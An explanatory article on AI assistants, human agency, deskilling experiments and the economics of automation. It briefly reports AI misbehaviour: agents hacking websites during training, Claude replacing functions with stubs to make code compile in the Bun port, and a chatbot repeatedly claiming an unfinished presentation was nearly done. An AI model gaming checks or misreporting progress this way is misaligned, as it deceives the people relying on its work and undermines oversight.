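# AI assistants, human agency, and whether people are still needed when AI outperforms them

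## What do "agency" and "needed" mean here?

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions, gives advice or does tasks at a person's request. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. The spread of these systems has started two arguments. The first is about whether people who rely on an assistant lose skill, judgement and control over their own lives. The second is about what people will still contribute once AI does most tasks better than they do. Writers often treat these as one question, but they are separate, and the answer to one can be encouraging while the answer to the other is not.

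By September 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and that only 16% of Americans expect AI to benefit society, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to harm both society and themselves. AI systems write reports and computer programs and build spreadsheets and slide decks, and the strongest have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Many now work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own using software tools. Agents sometimes go beyond the task, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots'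 to rival to Meta's Muse*, noted that OpenAI's own agents had gone on hacking websites and acting in unintended ways during training.

### One person's letters

A woman gets more mail than she can comfortably answer, including a rent increase from her landlord and a note from a friend whose father has died. At first she uses an AI assistant only for drafts. She decides what each letter is for, reads the draft, changes what sounds wrong and sends it. After some months she also asks it for advice, such as whether the rent increase is lawful and worth fighting. She still makes the decisions, but she mostly follows its recommendations. Later she gives it access to her mail, and it answers most letters before she sees them, flagging only a few for her.

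Companies already sell something close to that last stage. In TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'*, from September 2026, the journalist Eric Hal Schwartz described letting ChatGPT watch a Gmail inbox. It could interrupt only when a message created an obligation, and it had to have a reply drafted when it interrupted. OpenAI's "dots", released the same month, go further. They work through whatever apps the user has opened to them and, as Forlini reported, contact the person only when something requires review or attention. They ask before sensitive actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data. Subscribers to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan have also had them since 2 December. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that they "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices a price cut on a television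 its owner bought a few weeks ago, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

By the last stage, we can ask how the woman has changed and, separately, what she is still needed for. She might have kept all her skills but add nothing to the letters, or she might have forgotten how to argue with a landlord but still have to sign the lease.

### The parts of agency

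Agency is a person's power to form their own judgements, act on them competently, and affect what happens. This is a little wider than the definition that Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, use, which is the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around one. Their version leaves open whose judgement the action expresses, and with an assistant that is often the point in dispute. The wider definition has three parts, each with its own test:

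- Competence: can I do it?
- Judgement: is the choice mine?
- Influence: does my choice change anything?

People often lose one of these and keep the others. Someone with two broken wrists can't type a letter, but she can dictate what she thinks, and the letter will be just as effective. The woman in the dispute with her landlord might write well and win without making up her own mind about it, because she accepted every recommendation. A voter in a rigged election can be well informed and decide for herself, but her vote doesn't affect who governs.

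Approval buttons make it easy to confuse exercising judgement with having the competence to do it well. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes being in the posture of a decider at a given moment from having the skill that the posture requires. A person can recover the posture within a session by reducing the machine's input and thinking the problem through herself. The skill wears away over weeks to years of disuse and takes longer to recover. Relearning is faster than learning was, but she may need the skill before she has relearned it. So when a dot asks its owner to approve a refund request, it puts her in the posture of deciding, but she may not be able to tell a good request from a bad one. The paper warns that a design which restores only the posture may deliver "the experience of agency without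 its substance".

Delegating mental work to a tool, as people do with a shopping list, is called cognitive offloading, and it can leave a person with more agency than before. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and two-hour interviews in homes and offices. The main participants all used a chatbot daily, and the effect they reported most often was a stronger sense of agency. One parent in Singapore had known too little about support for an autistic son to ask clinicians the right questions. With a chatbot doing the background reading, the parent could test whether the clinicians were worth listening to, and so gained better judgement and probably some influence over the son's care.

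Participants in the same interviews also described losses, or fears of them. An American the study calls Travis was delighted with how a chatbot helped his data analysis, then caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Participants felt more capable in their own lives, but generally no better able to affect the labour market, government or the technology itself. A German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

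The study relies on feelings reported by a small group whom the researchers chose because they were heavy users, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded it. Beacock and colleagues grant that a reassuring chatbot could make people feel more capable without giving them any new ability. The study is better evidence that people can feel their competence and influence change separately than that either has actually changed.

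People have worried about offloading mental work since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make its users forgetful. He may well have been right about memory, but literate people kept their judgement, and writing let them influence readers they never met. Margondai and colleagues accept that earlier fears mostly proved unfounded, but give three reasons why AI could be different. First, a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves its user to decide what the sum is for, whereas an assistant can make that decision too. Second, an assistant can be designed to maximise the time people spend with it, which calculators were not. Third, a personalised assistant refines its model of the user with every exchange, while the user gets less practice.

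The point about deciding seems the strongest. The commercial point is about how companies make money now, which could change. The argument about the personal model fails, by the paper's own account, for systems that retain nothing about their users. A long-serving secretary also learns an employer's habits while the employer gets out of practice.

### Measuring a loss

Deskilling is losing a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work through which people learn it. If the woman with the letters has a teenage son who never has to write a difficult letter himself, he risks never-skilling.

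Dependence means being unable or unwilling to do something without the assistant, so a person who has the skill can still be dependent. Rhonda, a business owner in the study by Beacock and colleagues, asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and kept waiting while it told her the job was nearly finished. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she made the presentation herself. She evidently had the skill, but she went on using the chatbot.

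Interviews can't show whether an assistant changed someone's abilities, because people whose skills were already declining may have started using assistants sooner. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance determines who uses the assistant. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant is very probably the cause. Researchers can test people with the assistant or after taking it away, but only the test without it measures what people can do on their own.

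Experimenters usually report the result as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between the two groups in units of the spread of scores:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average, and g is d with a small correction for small samples. Suppose the scores on a writing test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group averages 75 while the other averages 70. Then d is the 5-point difference divided by 10, or 0.5. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.2 is a small one. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group. At 0.2 the figure is about 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. An effect size doesn't measure how long an effect lasts, so we can't infer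 from a large effect after an hour in a laboratory what ten years of daily use would do.

### Needed for what?

Suppose the assistant now writes better letters than the woman does. Whether she is still needed depends on what for.

She might be needed for the best result. Perhaps she knows that her landlord is proud and reacts badly to threats, and the letter is better for it. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than alone. Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Only synergy shows that the person adds something, because with augmentation she could make the AI's letter worse and still end up with a better one than she would have written unaided.

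Whether a person is needed enough for someone to pay them a living wage is a separate test. The employer of a clerk who answers letters will compare his wage with the price of compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. Economists distinguish between absolute and comparative advantage. A producer has an absolute advantage if it can make more of something than another producer with the same time or resources. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output to make that thing. A clerk who is worse than the machine at everything can still have a comparative advantage in something, but that doesn't mean the work will pay enough to cover his rent. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People use the term loosely, but for questions about wages the useful meaning is AI that can do all economically valuable work.

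A person may also be needed to decide, or to answer for a decision. The woman owes the rent no matter who wrote the letter agreeing to it, and if the letter was a mistake, the landlord will come to her. She therefore has a role even if all her edits make the wording worse.

Suppose a woman has an AI assistant write and send condolences to a friend whose father died. The assistant might word them better than she would. But the friend wanted to hear from her, and if he learned that she had neither written nor read the message, he would probably feel that he hadn't. The value of some paid work to the buyer also depends on a human doing it. The economist Alex Imas calls this work the relational sector.

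A person can be needed in one of these senses but not in others. A mother who knows her child's symptoms improves the diagnosis, but nobody pays her for it. A clerk may earn a wage for writing letters that a machine would write better, if the machine's time is worth more on other work. The law can require an official to sign a decision to which she contributed nothing. Many grandfathers are of no use to any employer, but their families depend on them.

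### Two earlier forecasts

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computing pioneer Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he wanted between people and computers to that between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect can't eat without the tree. He began his case with a log of his working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to put six sets of experimental results into comparable form, and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found that he was choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it is a good early argument that offloading work can widen a person's choices.

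In the partnership Licklider imagined, people would set goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare cases for which the computer had no routine, while computers did the routine work in between. He expected this arrangement to be temporary, though it would fill a "fairly long interim". People would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an estimate by a study group for the US Air Force, which proved decades too early, that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to build the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

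He had also noticed that in some large computer systems of the 1950s, the operators mainly did whatever had proved impractical to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". So he already knew that a person can be needed for the result and have very little say in it. His paper is about how well the work gets done and doesn't discuss wages.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took a much darker view. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He cited the scientists who built the atomic bomb as a warning of how a project can develop its own momentum, and called for more thought before the new inventions arrive. In a reply, Karin (2000), who ran a US supercomputing partnership, summed up Joy's worry as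 whether humanity would have any future at all. Whether people are needed does not settle whether they survive. Pensioners can live comfortably for decades after employers stop needing them, because they have savings, votes and families.

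## How does an assistant go from helping a person to replacing one?

A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs. A clerk who answers letters for a large landlord, for example, opens the mail, works out what each tenant wants, looks up the account, decides what the landlord can offer, writes the reply, and takes the phone call if the tenant is unhappy with it. An assistant that writes better replies than the clerk takes over one of these six tasks, and what happens to his job depends mostly on the other five.

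### From drafts to no one

At first the assistant does a task on request. For example, a clerk asks for a draft, reads it and sends it. The assistant needs access only to what he pastes in, and it doesn't have to be very reliable, because he can throw away bad drafts. It only has to save him more time than he spends checking them.

Later the assistant does a chain of tasks and brings him the result to approve. It reads the tenant's letter, finds the account, works out an offer and drafts the reply. The landlord has to give the assistant access to its records. Reliability also matters much more, because an early mistake spoils everything after it. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time, the whole chain goes right 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it goes right 36% of the time.

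Firms that give AI one step of a job tend to give it the neighbouring steps too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, give to people using AI, or hand to AI in unbroken runs. In the paper's data, a step was more likely to go to AI if AI already did the one beside it, and less of a job was automated when the steps suited to AI were scattered among other work. Each handover takes work, because a person has to check what the AI did and then start it again. So a firm may give AI a step that a person does better because it falls between two steps that AI does well.

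Once the assistant works alone and reports only exceptions, it has to recognise the cases it can't handle, and someone has to permit letters to go out unread. Whether that pays depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose checking a reply takes four minutes and catches every bad one, and rewriting a bad one takes 20. If a fraction f of replies are bad, checking costs 4 + 20f minutes per letter on average. Sending everything unread costs Lf, where L is the number of minutes it takes to clear up after a bad letter. Skipping the check is cheaper when

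f < 4 ÷ (L − 20)

If a bad reply takes an hour to clear up, the landlord can stop checking once fewer than one reply in 10 is bad. If it takes 17 hours, perhaps because the reply wrongly threatened a family with eviction, the landlord can stop only once fewer than one in 250 is bad.

Headline measures of AI progress are a poor guide to that limit. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the best-known one tracks the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. At an 80% success rate, the tasks are roughly a quarter as long, and for unsupervised work they are far shorter still. They also object to a popular claim that AI does professional tasks about a hundred times more cheaply than people, because it counts only the price of running the model and omits the cost of specifying the work, checking it and integrating it with other work.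 The models they surveyed are now well out of date, but an employer still has to pay those other costs.

The work needs no one only when the assistant also handles the exceptions and some person or company is willing and legally able to take responsibility for results nobody has looked at. The clerk can lose his job long before then. If ten clerks answer the landlord's letters and the assistant passes on one letter in ten, one or two clerks can handle the rest, unless the landlord sends far more letters.

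### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The effect of automation on the workers who stay depends on which tasks the machine took. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compared two occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks, such as basic record-keeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost many of their harder tasks, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

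| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

In their explanation, workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and they have to do every task that remains in the job. If a machine removes the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Each worker then produces more of the scarce expert work, so pay rises, but fewer people qualify for the job. If the machine removes the expert tasks, many more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

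Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 American occupations. They scored the expertise of each task from its official description, counting rare words specific to a field as a sign of expertise. Separately, occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. They grant that bookkeeping may instead have shrunk because faster clerks met all the demand there was. Lecture slides from an MIT economics course (2026) give a slightly more cautious version of the theory, in which an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks sees flat or falling wages if those were the expert tasks, and flat or falling employment if they were the easy ones.

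If an assistant sorts the mail and looks up accounts, the landlord's clerk is left with the difficult disputes and becomes harder to replace. But if it settles the disputes, he is left stuffing envelopes, which almost anyone can do. The theory assumes that people still have to do the remaining tasks. That was a safe assumption for most occupations between 1980 and 2018, but it is weaker now.

### When one human task is left

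Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start from the idea that a failure in one task can ruin the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the economist Michael Kremer built the original model in 1993. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Nobody wants most of a drummer. In the model, the qualities of the tasks multiply:

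value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose the clerk splits his day among five tasks and does each at a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The value of the result is the five qualities multiplied together, or 0.33. Machines then take over four of the tasks at 0.99 each. He now has the whole day for the fifth, and his quality there rises to 0.95. The result is now worth 0.91, nearly three times as much. If he doesn't do the fifth task, its quality is zero, and so is the value of the result.

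The worker's care on the fifth task also matters more when the other four are done better. Raising the fifth task from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.06 to the value when the others are at 0.8, but 0.14 when they are at 0.99. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that workers' income can rise while machines take over most of a job. They argue that the widely used indices of "exposure" to AI, which add up the share of a job's tasks that a machine could do, overstate how many people AI will displace.

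To take over the fifth task, the machine has to beat the 0.95 the clerk achieves when he concentrates on it, which is harder than beating the 0.8 he achieves when distracted. Once it does, he has nothing left to contribute to the job. His pay could rise for years and then stop. It might not rise at all if the last human task is one that anybody can do. A landlord who needs someone to press "approve" depends completely on that person but can still pay very little, because plenty of others could do it. Wages in an economy where no task needs a person are a separate problem.

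### What has happened in programming

Programming is the best place to study this shift, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. A programmer saves work in small batches called commits and proposes a finished change in a pull request. Traditionally, a colleague reviews the request before the change is merged into the main program. Every so often the team puts out a release, the version that users get.

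One striking case is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator moved all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in the code, seeing only the change and not the reasoning behind it. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

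Sumner still had plenty to do. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate between the languages, then tried the process on three files before the other 1,445. After that Sumner mostly watched the output and corrected the process when it went wrong. At one point Claude took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace the troublesome functions with stubs. The finished port broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed.

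The port was an enormous chain of tasks for approval, and Sumner merged the result. It shows that one person can now supervise work that used to take a team. But the conditions were unusually good. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked in either language. The landlord's clerk has nothing like that for his letters. The port also didn't put three engineers out of work, since by Sumner's account the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing bugs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is also describing his employer's own product.

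*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary work in an ordinary team. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. The requests had also grown longer, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pieces.

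To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

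Code review changed most. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval. It started moving from approval to exceptions because the reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone had shown that they were unnecessary. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

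These figures give no indication that the company needed fewer people. Total pull requests roughly tripled while output per developer doubled, so about 50% more people must have been contributing code by the end. Some of the additional contributors may have been managers, who made the largest proportional gains.

Human review is limited elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but under 30% of changes from people who run fleets of agents. Those people's changes were already reviewed less often in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

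AI tools have increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, to compare AI users with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

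The researchers blame human bottlenecks such as review, and estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without extra human effort, and a very high one that code could fully stand in for the effort. For a simple version with equal weights, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next step, both starting at 1:

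output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. With unlimited code and the same human effort, output rises by only 26%. As in the O-ring model, people limit total output, but here a single mistake cannot reduce it to zero.

The 0.25 figure describes tools in use between 2022 and 2026, and it isn't fixed. If AI also takes over reviewing and releasing, the work counted in H will no longer be human. The study also misses software that companies write for their own use. Its app store data show more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them.

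Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). The other 12% or so needed nobody, which is a lot for work that was entirely human a few years ago. The figure doesn't measure effort, so we can't tell whether the person typically spent a day or ten seconds on a change.

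Undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, and graduate enrolment fell by 27% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly. Journalists attribute the declines in computing to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That would fit Autor and Thompson's account of an occupation that loses its easy tasks and becomes harder to enter. But enrolment measures what teenagers and their parents expect of the job market, and they could be wrong.

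### When will AI outperform professionals generally?

Two recent forecasts of when AI will outperform human experts are about 20 years apart. The earlier one comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) reports that all its forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding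 record at predicting events, said 2047.

Some of the gap comes from the wording. With "every occupation", one profession that is hard to automate can delay the date for all of them, while "virtually all tasks" allows for a few exceptions. But top experts are a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so the wording can't explain a two-decade gap. Counting people who think it won't happen this century would make the panel's dates even later.

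Timing matters more, because the panel answered in April and May, while the AI Futures Project wrote in November, after moving its predicted dates much earlier. In its previous forecasts, even the author with the earliest estimate gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. A panel answering the same questions today would probably give earlier dates too.

The deeper disagreement is about whether AI speeds up AI development. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that it is already doing so at one laboratory. If that continues, each generation of models will help produce the next one sooner, and decades of progress could happen in a few years. If research behaves like the software on GitHub, AI will produce much more code, but progress will rise much less because it will be limited by whatever hasn't sped up, such as human judgement or the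 supply of compute.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since AI could have done much of the work without speeding it up. Both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. An employer that wants to act on them will still have to give the AI access to its records and decide who answers for the mistakes.

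## Does relying on an assistant make people less able on their own?

People who hand part of their work to an assistant get less practice at it. That may not matter until the assistant is unavailable or makes a mistake they have to catch. To test the effect, researchers have given people an assistant, taken it away, and measured what they can do alone. In most of these experiments, people who'd had help did worse than people who hadn't. In one careful experiment they did better, and a lot seems to depend on what people ask the assistant to do.

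### How it might happen

The simplest explanation is lack of practice. Psychologists call conditions "desirable difficulties" when they make practice feel harder but make the learning last longer, such as having to find and fix your own mistakes. A teenager who writes his own complaint to a phone company has to work out what he wants, try a sentence, see that it sounds rude, and try again. If an assistant writes the complaint for him, it will be better written, but he won't get that practice. Lack of practice could keep him from ever learning the skill (never-skilling) and cause his mother to lose a skill she already has (deskilling).

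People may also become less willing to persist. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that an assistant shifts people's sense of how long a task should take. After a few answers that each took two seconds, ten minutes of thinking feels like a lot. Each use could make unaided work seem like more effort and the next use more tempting, so people could come to depend on an assistant even if they kept their skills.

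Finally, people who always have help may misjudge what they can do without it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, point out that a fluent explanation can leave learners feeling they understand a method they have never applied. People can also underestimate their ability. Liu and colleagues argue that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they are capable of, and so give up too early.

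It matters which explanation is right because someone who has lost the skill has to relearn it, while someone who has only got used to quick answers might recover by the next morning.

### Ten minutes of help

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited and paid online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and building up to three-step problems. Roughly half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?" Then the sidebar disappeared, and both groups did the same three problems without help. Participants could skip any problem, and they knew their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The session took about 13 minutes.

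The second experiment used fractions again, with some fixes to the design. The third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American university entrance test, with five practice questions and three test questions. The table shows the results on the test problems, when GPT-5 was no longer available.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
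|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has the most dramatic result and the worst flaw. To keep out people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. So the AI group probably kept dozens of people who were as weak at fractions as those dropped from the control group.

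That could explain the whole gap. If such people were as common in the AI group as in the control group, about 44 extra stayed in. If none of those 44 solved any test problems, the other 141 must have averaged about 75%, no worse than the control group. This assumption is extreme, and the true distortion was probably smaller, but the first experiment is weak evidence on its own.

In the second experiment, everyone did three easy fractions before anyone had help, and Liu and colleagues dropped those who got all three wrong. The exclusions now removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a sidebar of worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the assistant, in case a sudden change on the screen was enough to put people off. With these changes, the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, an effect size of 0.20,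 or roughly one more failed problem for every five or six people. The gap in skipping shrank to three points and was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

The reading experiment found a larger effect, with a d of 0.42 for both solving and skipping. The AI group ended up with 85 people and the other group with 83. Most of the effect remained when Liu and colleagues dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups the same size.

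Giving up, rather than lost skill, could account for up to about half of the lost performance, because a skipped problem is also an unsolved one and the gap in skipping is about half the gap in solving in each experiment. It accounts for less if the people who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. That seems too strong, since people might skip a problem because they can't remember how to divide fractions.

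Some details of the design may have widened the gap. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem, so people who had worked it out earlier had a head start. In the second experiment, the instructions encouraged the AI group to use the AI and the control group to take their time and use pen and paper, which would leave people already working on paper better prepared when the AI was taken away.

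We also can't tell from the experiments whether the AI group got worse at fractions or just missed out on practice. The control group had just practised 11 or 12 fractions, with the correct solution on screen after every mistake, and no group spent the ten minutes doing something else. Missing out on practice is the more likely explanation, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes.

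### Answers or hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used GPT-5. About 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% hadn't used it. People who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

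This comparison doesn't establish that hints are safe or that answers are harmful, because participants were randomly assigned access to GPT-5 but chose what to ask it. The groups had done about equally well on three easy fractions at the start, but that doesn't show whether some participants were bored or in a hurry to collect their $3.40.

The people who ignored GPT-5 practised without help, just as the control group did, yet they solved 89% of the test problems against the control group's 77%. Ignoring an assistant can't have taught them more about fractions than not having one. There were only 37 of them, so chance may have contributed, but they were probably also more able or more determined from the start. If so, the people who asked for answers may have been less determined, and would have done worse than average even without AI.

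Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Fan (2026) summarises the results in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. Ordinary GPT-4 raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions had no detectable deficit in the exam. This is some causal evidence that the kind of help matters, although the students given hints may have had a deficit that the trial didn't detect.

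### Learning a new tool at work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill that employers are more likely to care about than fractions. They gave 52 software engineers two small tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as counting seconds while other work continues. All the engineers could search the web, and half also had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

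The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The effect size was 0.74, well above medium, but it is very uncertain because each group had only 26 people. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.2 to 1.3. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time. But some of its users spent up to 11 minutes working out what to ask.

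The screen recordings that Shen and Tamkin watched provide the best evidence for the explanation based on practice. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical engineer with AI. Engineers can learn from some of those errors. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up a piece of work but never runs it, and fixing that requires learning how Trio handles such work. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so extra effort didn't help unless it involved thinking.

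The recordings also show that people used the assistant in different ways. Four people handed the whole task to the assistant, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose their own methods, so the differences in scores may come from the people rather than the methods, as with Liu and colleagues' hints.

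More than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes them as "mostly junior". The control group did better on average at every level of experience, so programming experience doesn't seem to protect people from learning less about a new tool when an assistant does the work.

The engineers with AI were partly aware that they had learned less. They rated their own learning lower than the control group did, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding. The students in Bastani's trial, by contrast, did not recognise that their performance had dropped, according to Maier and colleagues. So people sometimes, but not always, misjudge what they have learned from an assistant.

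One reason for caution is that Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as they could, and none of them needed Trio after that day. An engineer who has to maintain the code next month has a reason to ask more questions.

### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students could use ChatGPT or similar tools and the rest could not, with supervisors in the room. Everyone then took a test without AI. The students who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, an effect size of 0.28. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, an effect size of 0.21, and they also wrote better essays without help.

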